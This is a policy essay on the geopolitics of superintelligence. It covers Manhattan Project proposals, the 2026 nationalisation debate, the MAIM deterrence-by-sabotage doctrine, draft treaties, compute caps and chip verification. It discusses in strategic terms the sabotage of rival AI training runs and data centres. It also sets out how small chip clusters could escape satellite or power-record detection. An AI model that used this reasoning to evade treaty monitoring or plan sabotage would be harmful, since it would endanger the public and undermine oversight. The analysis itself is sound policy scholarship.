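If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Anything that lets the two sides check on each other makes each more confident that the other will hold back, and a publicly announced Manhattan Project makes both less confident.

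The result depends on the United States valuing mutual restraint (4) above winning alone (3). If those payoffs were swapped, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Katzke and Futerman believe that the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny make even a victory worse than restraint. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be survivable and a Chinese one might not be. This is their main disagreement, and it depends on how hard superintelligence would be to control, which nobody has good evidence about.

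Supporters of a project can reply that restraint requires a trustworthy way to detect cheating, which did not exist in 2024, and that China might race anyway. Aschenbrenner also saw a lead as the main source of safety, because the country ahead could use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. But he wrote in Situational Awareness that the United States would have to protect its data centres against sabotage or outright assault, so he accepted much of what Katzke and Futerman say about how rivals would react.

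Other critics worry that secrecy would harm safety research. Much of what researchers know about the faults of AI models comes from people outside the companies that built them, who test released models, publish their methods and correct one another. A classified project would cut itself off from most of these people. It could also make dissent within the government harder, as Groves's control of secret information did in the 1940s.

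Aschenbrenner answered that precautions are worthless if someone has already stolen the weights, because everyone's safety then depends on the thief's precautions. He also pointed out that companies already keep their most important methods secret. Both are good arguments for guarding weights and algorithms, but weaker ones for classifying research on how models fail. A government could in principle publish that research while keeping weights and algorithms secret, though the Smyth Report showed how hard it is to draw such a line.

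CSIS has raised a more practical objection, that AI depends on a network of chip designers, factories, cloud providers, model developers and customers. Several of the essential firms are foreign. Developers also learn a great deal from how hundreds of millions of people use their products, which is feedback a bomb programme did not need. A government that pulled a few hundred researchers out of this network might make them less productive.

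Supporters can fairly reply that the Manhattan Project relied on DuPont and Union Carbide, and that both Aschenbrenner and the Commission proposed to work through companies. But the more a project resembles ordinary contracting, the less it delivers of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Companies that keep their customers, foreign suppliers and thousands of employees are harder to protect from spies, and their chief executives still make most decisions.

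### The nationalisation dispute of 2026

In 2026 the debate shifted from a project that might create superintelligence to the ownership of existing AI companies. The shift began with a dispute over military use of AI, in which the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says this dispute drew public attention to a question previously discussed mostly by safety researchers and in classified settings. It also warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. People used the word that year for anything from a small shareholding to a complete takeover. According to Futurism, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had thought about the government nationalising AI companies and that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

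Altman was nevertheless promoting a milder form of public ownership. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to administration officials, and in April had proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a share in the growth from AI. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much stronger version, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to ordinary Americans.

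Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters. The Cato Institute counted about 20 private companies, including Intel, in which his administration already held shares or similar rights. In July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American public funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

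David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power, and that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, classed both government ownership and bans on development as extreme proposals. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and Lichtenberg worried that a government that bought shares might be bailing out the company's investors. Sanders's tax avoids this by taking the shares without paying for them. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the government would nationalise their companies.

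These plans have little in common with the Manhattan Project. A 5% stake would give the Treasury some income but almost no say in what a company builds. Sanders's 50% stake could give the government control, but he wanted it mainly to share out wealth and restrain the companies at home. None of the plans would move researchers to secure sites, protect model weights or merge the leading developers, which were Aschenbrenner's reasons for involving the state.

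Arguments for a full takeover came later in the year. In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives had captured two companies whose founders had promised to put humanity first. The markets did not reject Anthropic, at least at first. Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. In October, Ackerman (2026) made the nuclear argument directly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to oligarchs.

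A government that agreed with Ackerman would still have to make the takeover work. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the blogger jhallard examined this question in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* and stressed tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that lets a team train a frontier model. The state can seize data centres and copy weights, but the people who know how to build the next model can resign. Groves had less trouble keeping his scientists, because they had joined during a war and most believed they were racing Hitler.

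## 2025: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman had warned that China might sabotage an American crash programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, based a plan on that expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They wanted the great powers to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in most other respects. The first part, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), has drawn most of the attention.

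### The case against an American Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and his co-authors shared Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence could give one country command over all others, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would succeed only if rivals stood by while the United States gained that power or lost control of what it had built, and they thought no nuclear-armed state would do so. The original project was secret, and neither Germany nor Japan had a practical way to attack Oak Ridge or Hanford. An AI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can find, and China has spies, hackers and missiles that could reach them.

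They also feared that a race would make AI development less safe. The quickest route to superintelligence is probably an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. People would have little time to check the results, and a government afraid of losing its lead would be reluctant to pause.

### How MAIM would work

The argument starts with a rival's fears. If the United States built superintelligence first and kept control of it, the country might soon have weapons that China could not match, perhaps including some that could disable China's nuclear forces. If the United States lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. American promises to use the system peacefully would not reassure China much, because nobody could enforce them once the system existed.

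The rival would then need to find out about the project in time. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service could learn much of what the researchers were doing.

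A rival that found a threatening project could respond in stages. It might begin with covert sabotage that spoils a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this an escalation ladder. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down before the next.

A government that expected this response would see little point in making the attempt, since it would spend a fortune on a project that its rivals would wreck and might start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected a standoff in which the leading states stay roughly level and develop AI more cautiously. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the argument for general readers in TIME, predicted that MAIM would become the default whether or not anyone planned it. Governments could make it safer by discussing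 what would provoke them, agreeing on ways to inspect one another's data centres, and not fortifying those data centres against attack.

The advice against fortification resembles the logic of the ABM Treaty, which left each superpower's population exposed. But here the exposed assets would be private companies' most valuable property, and the companies' owners and insurers would want to protect it.

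### Non-proliferation and competitiveness

The second part of the strategy treats advanced chips somewhat like fissile material. Officials would license exports and track each chip to make smuggling harder. Developers would guard their model weights against theft and build safeguards into their models to keep users from getting expert help in making a virus or attacking a power grid. The United States and China could both support this part, since neither wants terrorists to have such help. The Cold War superpowers had a similar shared interest in the NPT.

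The third part is about national strength. The United States would make more AI chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its main supply, and secure its own production of military drones. It would also write laws for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and prepare for the political strain of rapid automation.

Good security against terrorists can conflict with MAIM. The better a developer protects its weights and plans, the less a foreign government can see and the harder it is to sabotage the work quietly. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to adopt the very highest level of cybersecurity.

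### How closely MAIM resembles MAD

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), which rests on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that AI clearly fails or may fail each of them. The four most important are a visible act that triggers the response, certainty about who committed it, a response the other side cannot prevent, and a shared belief in the stakes.

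A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, so a government can advance without any single step seeming worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, explains why red lines are hard to draw. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, whatever its developer meant it for. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign spy would know even less. Developers can also add to a model's abilities after training.

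Hendrycks has proposed drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems conduct research without people. He believes this process would take months to reach superintelligence and that rivals would notice. Abecassis replies that this is the last possible moment to react, and that some researchers expect the process to move too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines. They also argue that threats need not be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

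That example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would recognise a national blackout as a disaster, whereas two governments looking at the same AI company could honestly disagree about whether anything dangerous was happening. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, as they did in Epoch AI's study of Horinger, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to develop a new model. This is the central criticism in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis notes that a government would need those inspections to know when to make the threat.

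Attribution is less of a problem for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. A state that retaliates for a nuclear strike must know who launched it, whereas a saboteur only has to know whose project to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that critics have judged a form of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel than MAD. The correction is fair, but a government may mistake anonymous sabotage for an ordinary fault and miss the warning, or guess wrongly about the culprit and punish a state that did nothing. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

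Under MAD, enough submarines survive any first strike to make retaliation nearly certain. Sabotage is less certain to work, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

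Physical attacks also have limits. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Companies could spread training across many sites or put chips underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defences would take significant time and effort and make the project less competitive, and that powerful states could block the fragile supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Their reply is convincing about the near future, but if dispersal is slow, a government that wants to race has a strong reason to start early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

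The last condition is that rivals agree on what is at stake. Leaders in Washington and Moscow both understood what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. There is no such agreement about superintelligence, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to it. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes might well change, but Hiroshima did much to change opinion about the bomb, and deterrence over AI would have to work before any comparable demonstration of the danger.

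Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War was comparatively stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly prepares to do so. Nuclear powers also have not always attacked before a rival caught up. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

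### When the threat deters and when it backfires

RAND has found that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma. MAIM is an attempt to escape that dilemma by making racing less attractive.

Suppose one state leads in AI and a rival watches it. If the leader holds back, both score zero. A monopoly on superintelligence would be worth 60 to the leader and −80 to the rival. If the rival stops the project, the leader scores −40, because it has wasted its investment and risked a wider conflict. With *s* as the chance that the rival detects and stops the project, the leader's average score from racing is:

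60 × (1 − *s*) − 40 × *s*

This falls below zero once *s* is above 60%. Suppose the leader can also work in secret, at a loss of 10 because small, scattered sites are less efficient.

| The leader's choice | Chance that the rival stops it | Leader's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | None | 0 |
| Race openly | 70% | −10 |
| Race in secret, poorly hidden | 55% | −5 |
| Race in secret, well hidden | 30% | +20 |

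The threat of sabotage deters open and badly hidden projects. But if the leader can hide its work well, the threat pushes it into a secret project, which is worse for everyone because outsiders can no longer check the project's safety.

The rival must also be willing to act. An attack with a 70% chance of success reduces its expected loss by 56 (0.7 × 80). If the attack has a 10% chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 200, that risk adds an expected loss of 20, so attacking is still worthwhile. If the chance of war is above 28%, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and a leader who knows this can ignore the threat.

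The danger of war grows if the rival expects an attack to become less effective. Suppose the rival suspects a bid for monopoly but will not be sure until next year. If an attack would work just as well then, the rival should wait, since attacking now risks a war over what may be an ordinary commercial project. But if the leader is moving its chips underground, and an attack's chance of success will fall from 70% to 20%, a later attack would save only 16 and still cause a loss of 20, so it would not be worthwhile even if the rival were then certain. The rival now does better to attack immediately if it thinks there is more than about a 36% chance (20 ÷ 56) that the leader is seeking a monopoly, which means it could rationally start a war over a project it believes is probably harmless.

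This supports the advice not to fortify data centres, at least while a rival can still destroy them. The danger is greatest while they are being fortified. The calculation also shows that the argument depends heavily on the 40 points the leader loses when its project fails. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that a state loses about as much by abandoning an AI programme as by having it destroyed. If they are right, the leader loses nothing extra when its project fails, and racing openly is worth 18 even with a 70% chance of failure.

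Abecassis concludes that the saboteur would have to threaten more than the project itself. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the opponent suffer even if the act succeeds. Denial is usually less likely to cause escalation. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which reintroduces the risk of war.

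Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clear. Both effects seem likely. But a rival also has the most reason to attack early when a government fortifies its project and refuses inspection.

### The risk of escalation and the alternatives

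A Chinese government considering even a cyberattack would have to consider the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in the 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might also mistake a serious Chinese warning for a bluff. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

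Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, since frightened governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM. They add that agreed warnings and gradual escalation would make a sudden attack less likely. They are right that the temptation would exist without their doctrine, but a public threat adds pressure to act early, because a government that has promised to act on certain signs looks weak if it waits for better evidence.

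Mazarr's alternative is based on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one country gains control over the rest. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling behind, and would hide, disperse and fortify its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over either winning the race or slowing it, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

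If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, resilience is the better policy because there will be no monopoly to prevent, but if AI that recursively improves itself can turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap, his plan would protect the project that rivals fear most. MIRI proposes to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor this more easily, but governments would have to temporarily give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

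### Whether an AI lead could weaken nuclear deterrence

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a country with inferior AI could still defend itself with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy argued in an 80,000 Hours interview that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, even a very large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another. If AI undermined that deterrence, the leading country could coerce its rivals in ways no state can now.

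Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead in AI could let one country undermine another's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, then shoot down any missiles the surviving forces launch. Pimpale thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle to this than physics. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading country could afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. He estimates that this would cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to an attack.

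His central measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million, a defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each will run out of money first, while one whose interceptors cost $100,000 has the advantage.

The second price is a hundredth of the first, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold reduction, which would only make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on his own evidence. Research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. He gives some evidence that this is possible. A device that satellites use to navigate by the stars can sell for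 over $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand. Still, the scenario needs similar savings almost everywhere, as well as ways of tracking submarines that nobody has shown to work at this scale.

Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems off any outside network, and if an attack missed only a few dozen warheads, the attacker would still lose its cities. But governments may react to the fear long before anyone builds the satellites. Pimpale expects a country that is falling behind to enlarge its arsenal and prepare to launch at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

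A country that is behind in AI could also sabotage the leader's AI, as MAIM predicts, but only until the leader has trained the systems it needs. A treaty limiting interceptors or military computing would be safer. Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to sign one, since only the country behind would gain. The possibility of sabotage might give the leader a reason, which is close to what Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind.

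### Whether any government has adopted MAIM

Delaney has put rough numbers on the chance that events will follow the theory. He gives 70% to China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives 60% to China carrying out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then 60% to the United States backing down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

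These are one researcher's guesses. They imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, though he does not state this figure himself. By this estimate, MAIM leads to open confrontation between nuclear powers in two cases for every three in which it works.

No government had publicly adopted MAIM by December 2026. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think about AI this way. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Either government may be spying on the other's AI companies or preparing to disrupt them, as intelligence services do with many important industries. Doing so in secret would not amount to MAIM, because a threat can deter only if the other side knows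 about it.

American policy has come closer to the rest of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The November 2026 chip rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced computing power abroad, and the government has encouraged chip factories at home. The match is still only partial, since the administration had agreed in January to consider selling H200 chips to China.

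## 2023 to 2026: draft treaties and how they could be checked

Unlike a threat of sabotage, a treaty needs the other side's consent, but it could put each side's inspectors in the other's data centres. MAIM would probably need such inspections to work. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and campaigners drafted several AI treaties, mostly without government involvement. Nearly all follow one of four nuclear precedents: international ownership under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the bargain of the NPT, numerical ceilings like those in SALT and START, or bans on particular kinds of missile.

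### A world monopoly or a club of states

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced development, jointly support the consortium and share the benefits. Developers of narrow AI could carry on as before. The proposal shares the main strength of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, because a company's very large training run would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what the company intended to do with it.

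The 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries would offer less protection if applied to AI. A consortium could spread out its data centres, but a government that copied the weights of the consortium's best model would not need to seize anything else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban and what rules would enforce it, so the inspectors' powers and the penalties remain undecided.

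*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁷ operations and requiring a licence from 10²⁵, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals. *A Narrow Path* also calls for on-site inspectors, official approval before training starts, and switches that can shut chips down.

"Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's 2024 framework, is closer to the NPT. It would bind only the states that join, and O'Keefe expected the United States and its allies to lead. Members would accept regulation at home in return for a share of AI's benefits, and the main penalty for staying out would be losing access to chips. The framework lists commitments but is not a draft treaty with thresholds and an inspectorate.

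Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a related option, "NPT+", in which states would stop advanced AI from spreading and also accept rules on their own use of it. The NPT has no such rules for the five nuclear-weapon states. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, even though states would lose some sovereignty, so their work can partly be grouped with MAGIC.

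A club is the easiest of these schemes to start because it does not need China's agreement. Without that agreement, however, it can restrain China only by withholding chips, which American export controls already try to do. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

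### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, in which each has a veto, and try to bring in every other country. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts IAEA inspections this way, under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

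The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used more than that, roughly 3 × 10²⁴, to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. To prevent developers from getting round the ban by improving older models, the agreement would limit further training of those models to 10²³ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

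Scher and colleagues would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored building. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather all such groups, although an appendix allows two years for tracking down the smallest, which seems more realistic. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

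In response to a violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware behind a banned project, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. The attacking state would have to announce its target and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This provision is close to MAIM in treaty form, but the draft uses numerical red lines in place of the vague ones that David Abecassis, who co-wrote it, had criticised in MAIM.

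A government could leave the agreement on a year's notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. The NPT requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep its facilities, as North Korea did. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement.

### Narrow limits on military uses

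Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, favor much narrower limits. They think states might agree to restrict particular uses of military AI that look especially dangerous. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states promising not to use industry in war. Much military AI will predict when engines need repair or sort images, and nobody could say where such a ban should begin.

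Even a narrow ban is hard to check if it depends on software. A missile guided by AI can look the same as one without it, and a government can install new software after the inspectors leave. Several Cold War treaties avoided a similar problem with hidden warheads by restricting whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. Scharre and Lamberth suggest doing the same with AI. States that fear swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including those a person steers. They could also agree on how uncrewed warships should behave near other vessels, since every navy can observe that behavior.

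Such an agreement would bind the states whose armed forces use the weapon and set thresholds for features such as size, weight and payload. Each government could watch the others with its own satellites and ships, and the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be that rivals stopped complying too. The wording matters a great deal. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned shells filled with poison gas but overlooked canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons work better when they name the weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind people does.

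These limits are the easiest to check, but they would leave companies free to train any model they liked. They also cannot cover some of the most worrying military uses. For example, no outsider could see whether a government had given AI a role in commanding its nuclear forces.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors have measuring instruments that AI inspectors lack. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can measure how dangerous a model is, so most of the draft treaties rely on measuring the compute that went into it.

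### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Compute is an indirect measure of danger, but officials can estimate it before training starts. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues prefer compute to tests of a finished model, which can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They call their proposed cap on compute a "Compute Pause Button".

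An example shows what such a cap controls. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers. The developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million) ≈ 29,000 chips

Now suppose researchers find algorithms that produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations. The same developer then needs only 10²⁵ operations and 2,900 chips. If the treaty still caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, this run is now legal, and a developer that trains up to the cap gets a model that would once have taken 10²⁷ operations. To ban the same models as before, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²⁵ and find sites a tenth of the size.

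Scher and colleagues cite a past trend in which the compute needed fell by two thirds a year. If that trend continues, the compute needed will fall tenfold in just over two years. A single invention can also produce much of that reduction at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

The proposals differ a thousandfold in where they put the ban. The last column applies the same arithmetic to each.

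| Proposal | Licence or monitoring from | Ban above | Chips needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 290,000 |
| Compute Pause Button | Not specified | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 290 |

A high cap is easier to enforce because only a few very large sites could break it, but better algorithms will make it useless sooner. MIRI's low cap can withstand more algorithmic progress, but enforcing it requires policing far smaller groups of chips.

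The existing data centres are also very large by these standards. Colossus 2, the largest, could perform the 10²⁶ operations in about two days if it sustained the same speed per chip. Huawei's campus at Horinger would take five weeks. Some authors therefore want to limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a run. *A Narrow Path* proposes a ceiling of 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly 10,000 H100s at their rated speed. Such a cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, which gives inspectors much more time. But the ceiling would require the United States and China to break up or shut down existing data centres.

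Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators lower the cap quickly, without a new treaty each time. Experts would run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the cap accordingly when a model matched an older one while using less compute. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. Lowering the cap could work for several years, but each reduction brings more companies and universities under the rules, and eventually a training run over the cap would need too few chips to detect.

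Scher and colleagues would instead slow the efficiency gains. Their agreement would ban research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, spreads training over many small sites or produces better AI chips. They think governments could enforce this because so few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work.

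The rest of the agreement depends on the research ban. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unwatched, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations on the draft's assumption of faster 8-bit arithmetic. If research made training ten times as efficient, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 73 days. But it is hard to be optimistic about the ban. In 1939 Szilard could not keep a much smaller group of physicists quiet for more than a few months, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

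Developers can also raise a model's abilities without a large new training run. They can train an existing model further, transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, enlarge a model after its first training, or let it compute for longer when it answers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). MIRI's limit on further training covers some of these methods, but not longer computing at the time of use. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to speed up AI research, and warned that more capable ones would force governments to police how people use AI as well as how they train it. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

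### Finding and counting chips

Two studies from 2023 shaped later work on verification. Baker's suggested that inspectors focus on hardware. Yonadav Shavit's described how they might do this, by tracking each advanced chip from the factory and then inspecting a sample of chips to see what their owners had run on them.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors there could record every AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, and that governments could halt production at any plant that refused inspections. China's chip industry would have to accept the same inspectors, and Beijing might see that as an attempt to learn how it copes with American export controls.

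However, the world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unexplained. A million chips would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example, or more than 300 after the tenfold gain.

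Investigators can look for cooling equipment from above, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's work on detection with MIRI's calculation of how soon each site could pass its cap.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 1.2 days |
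| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Satellites could therefore detect the 29,000 chips in the example but might miss the 2,900. In a single test, a program written by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test used public images, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

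Electricity records can help identify data centres if the local power company co-operates, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. Investigators could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, of which one estimate counts between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

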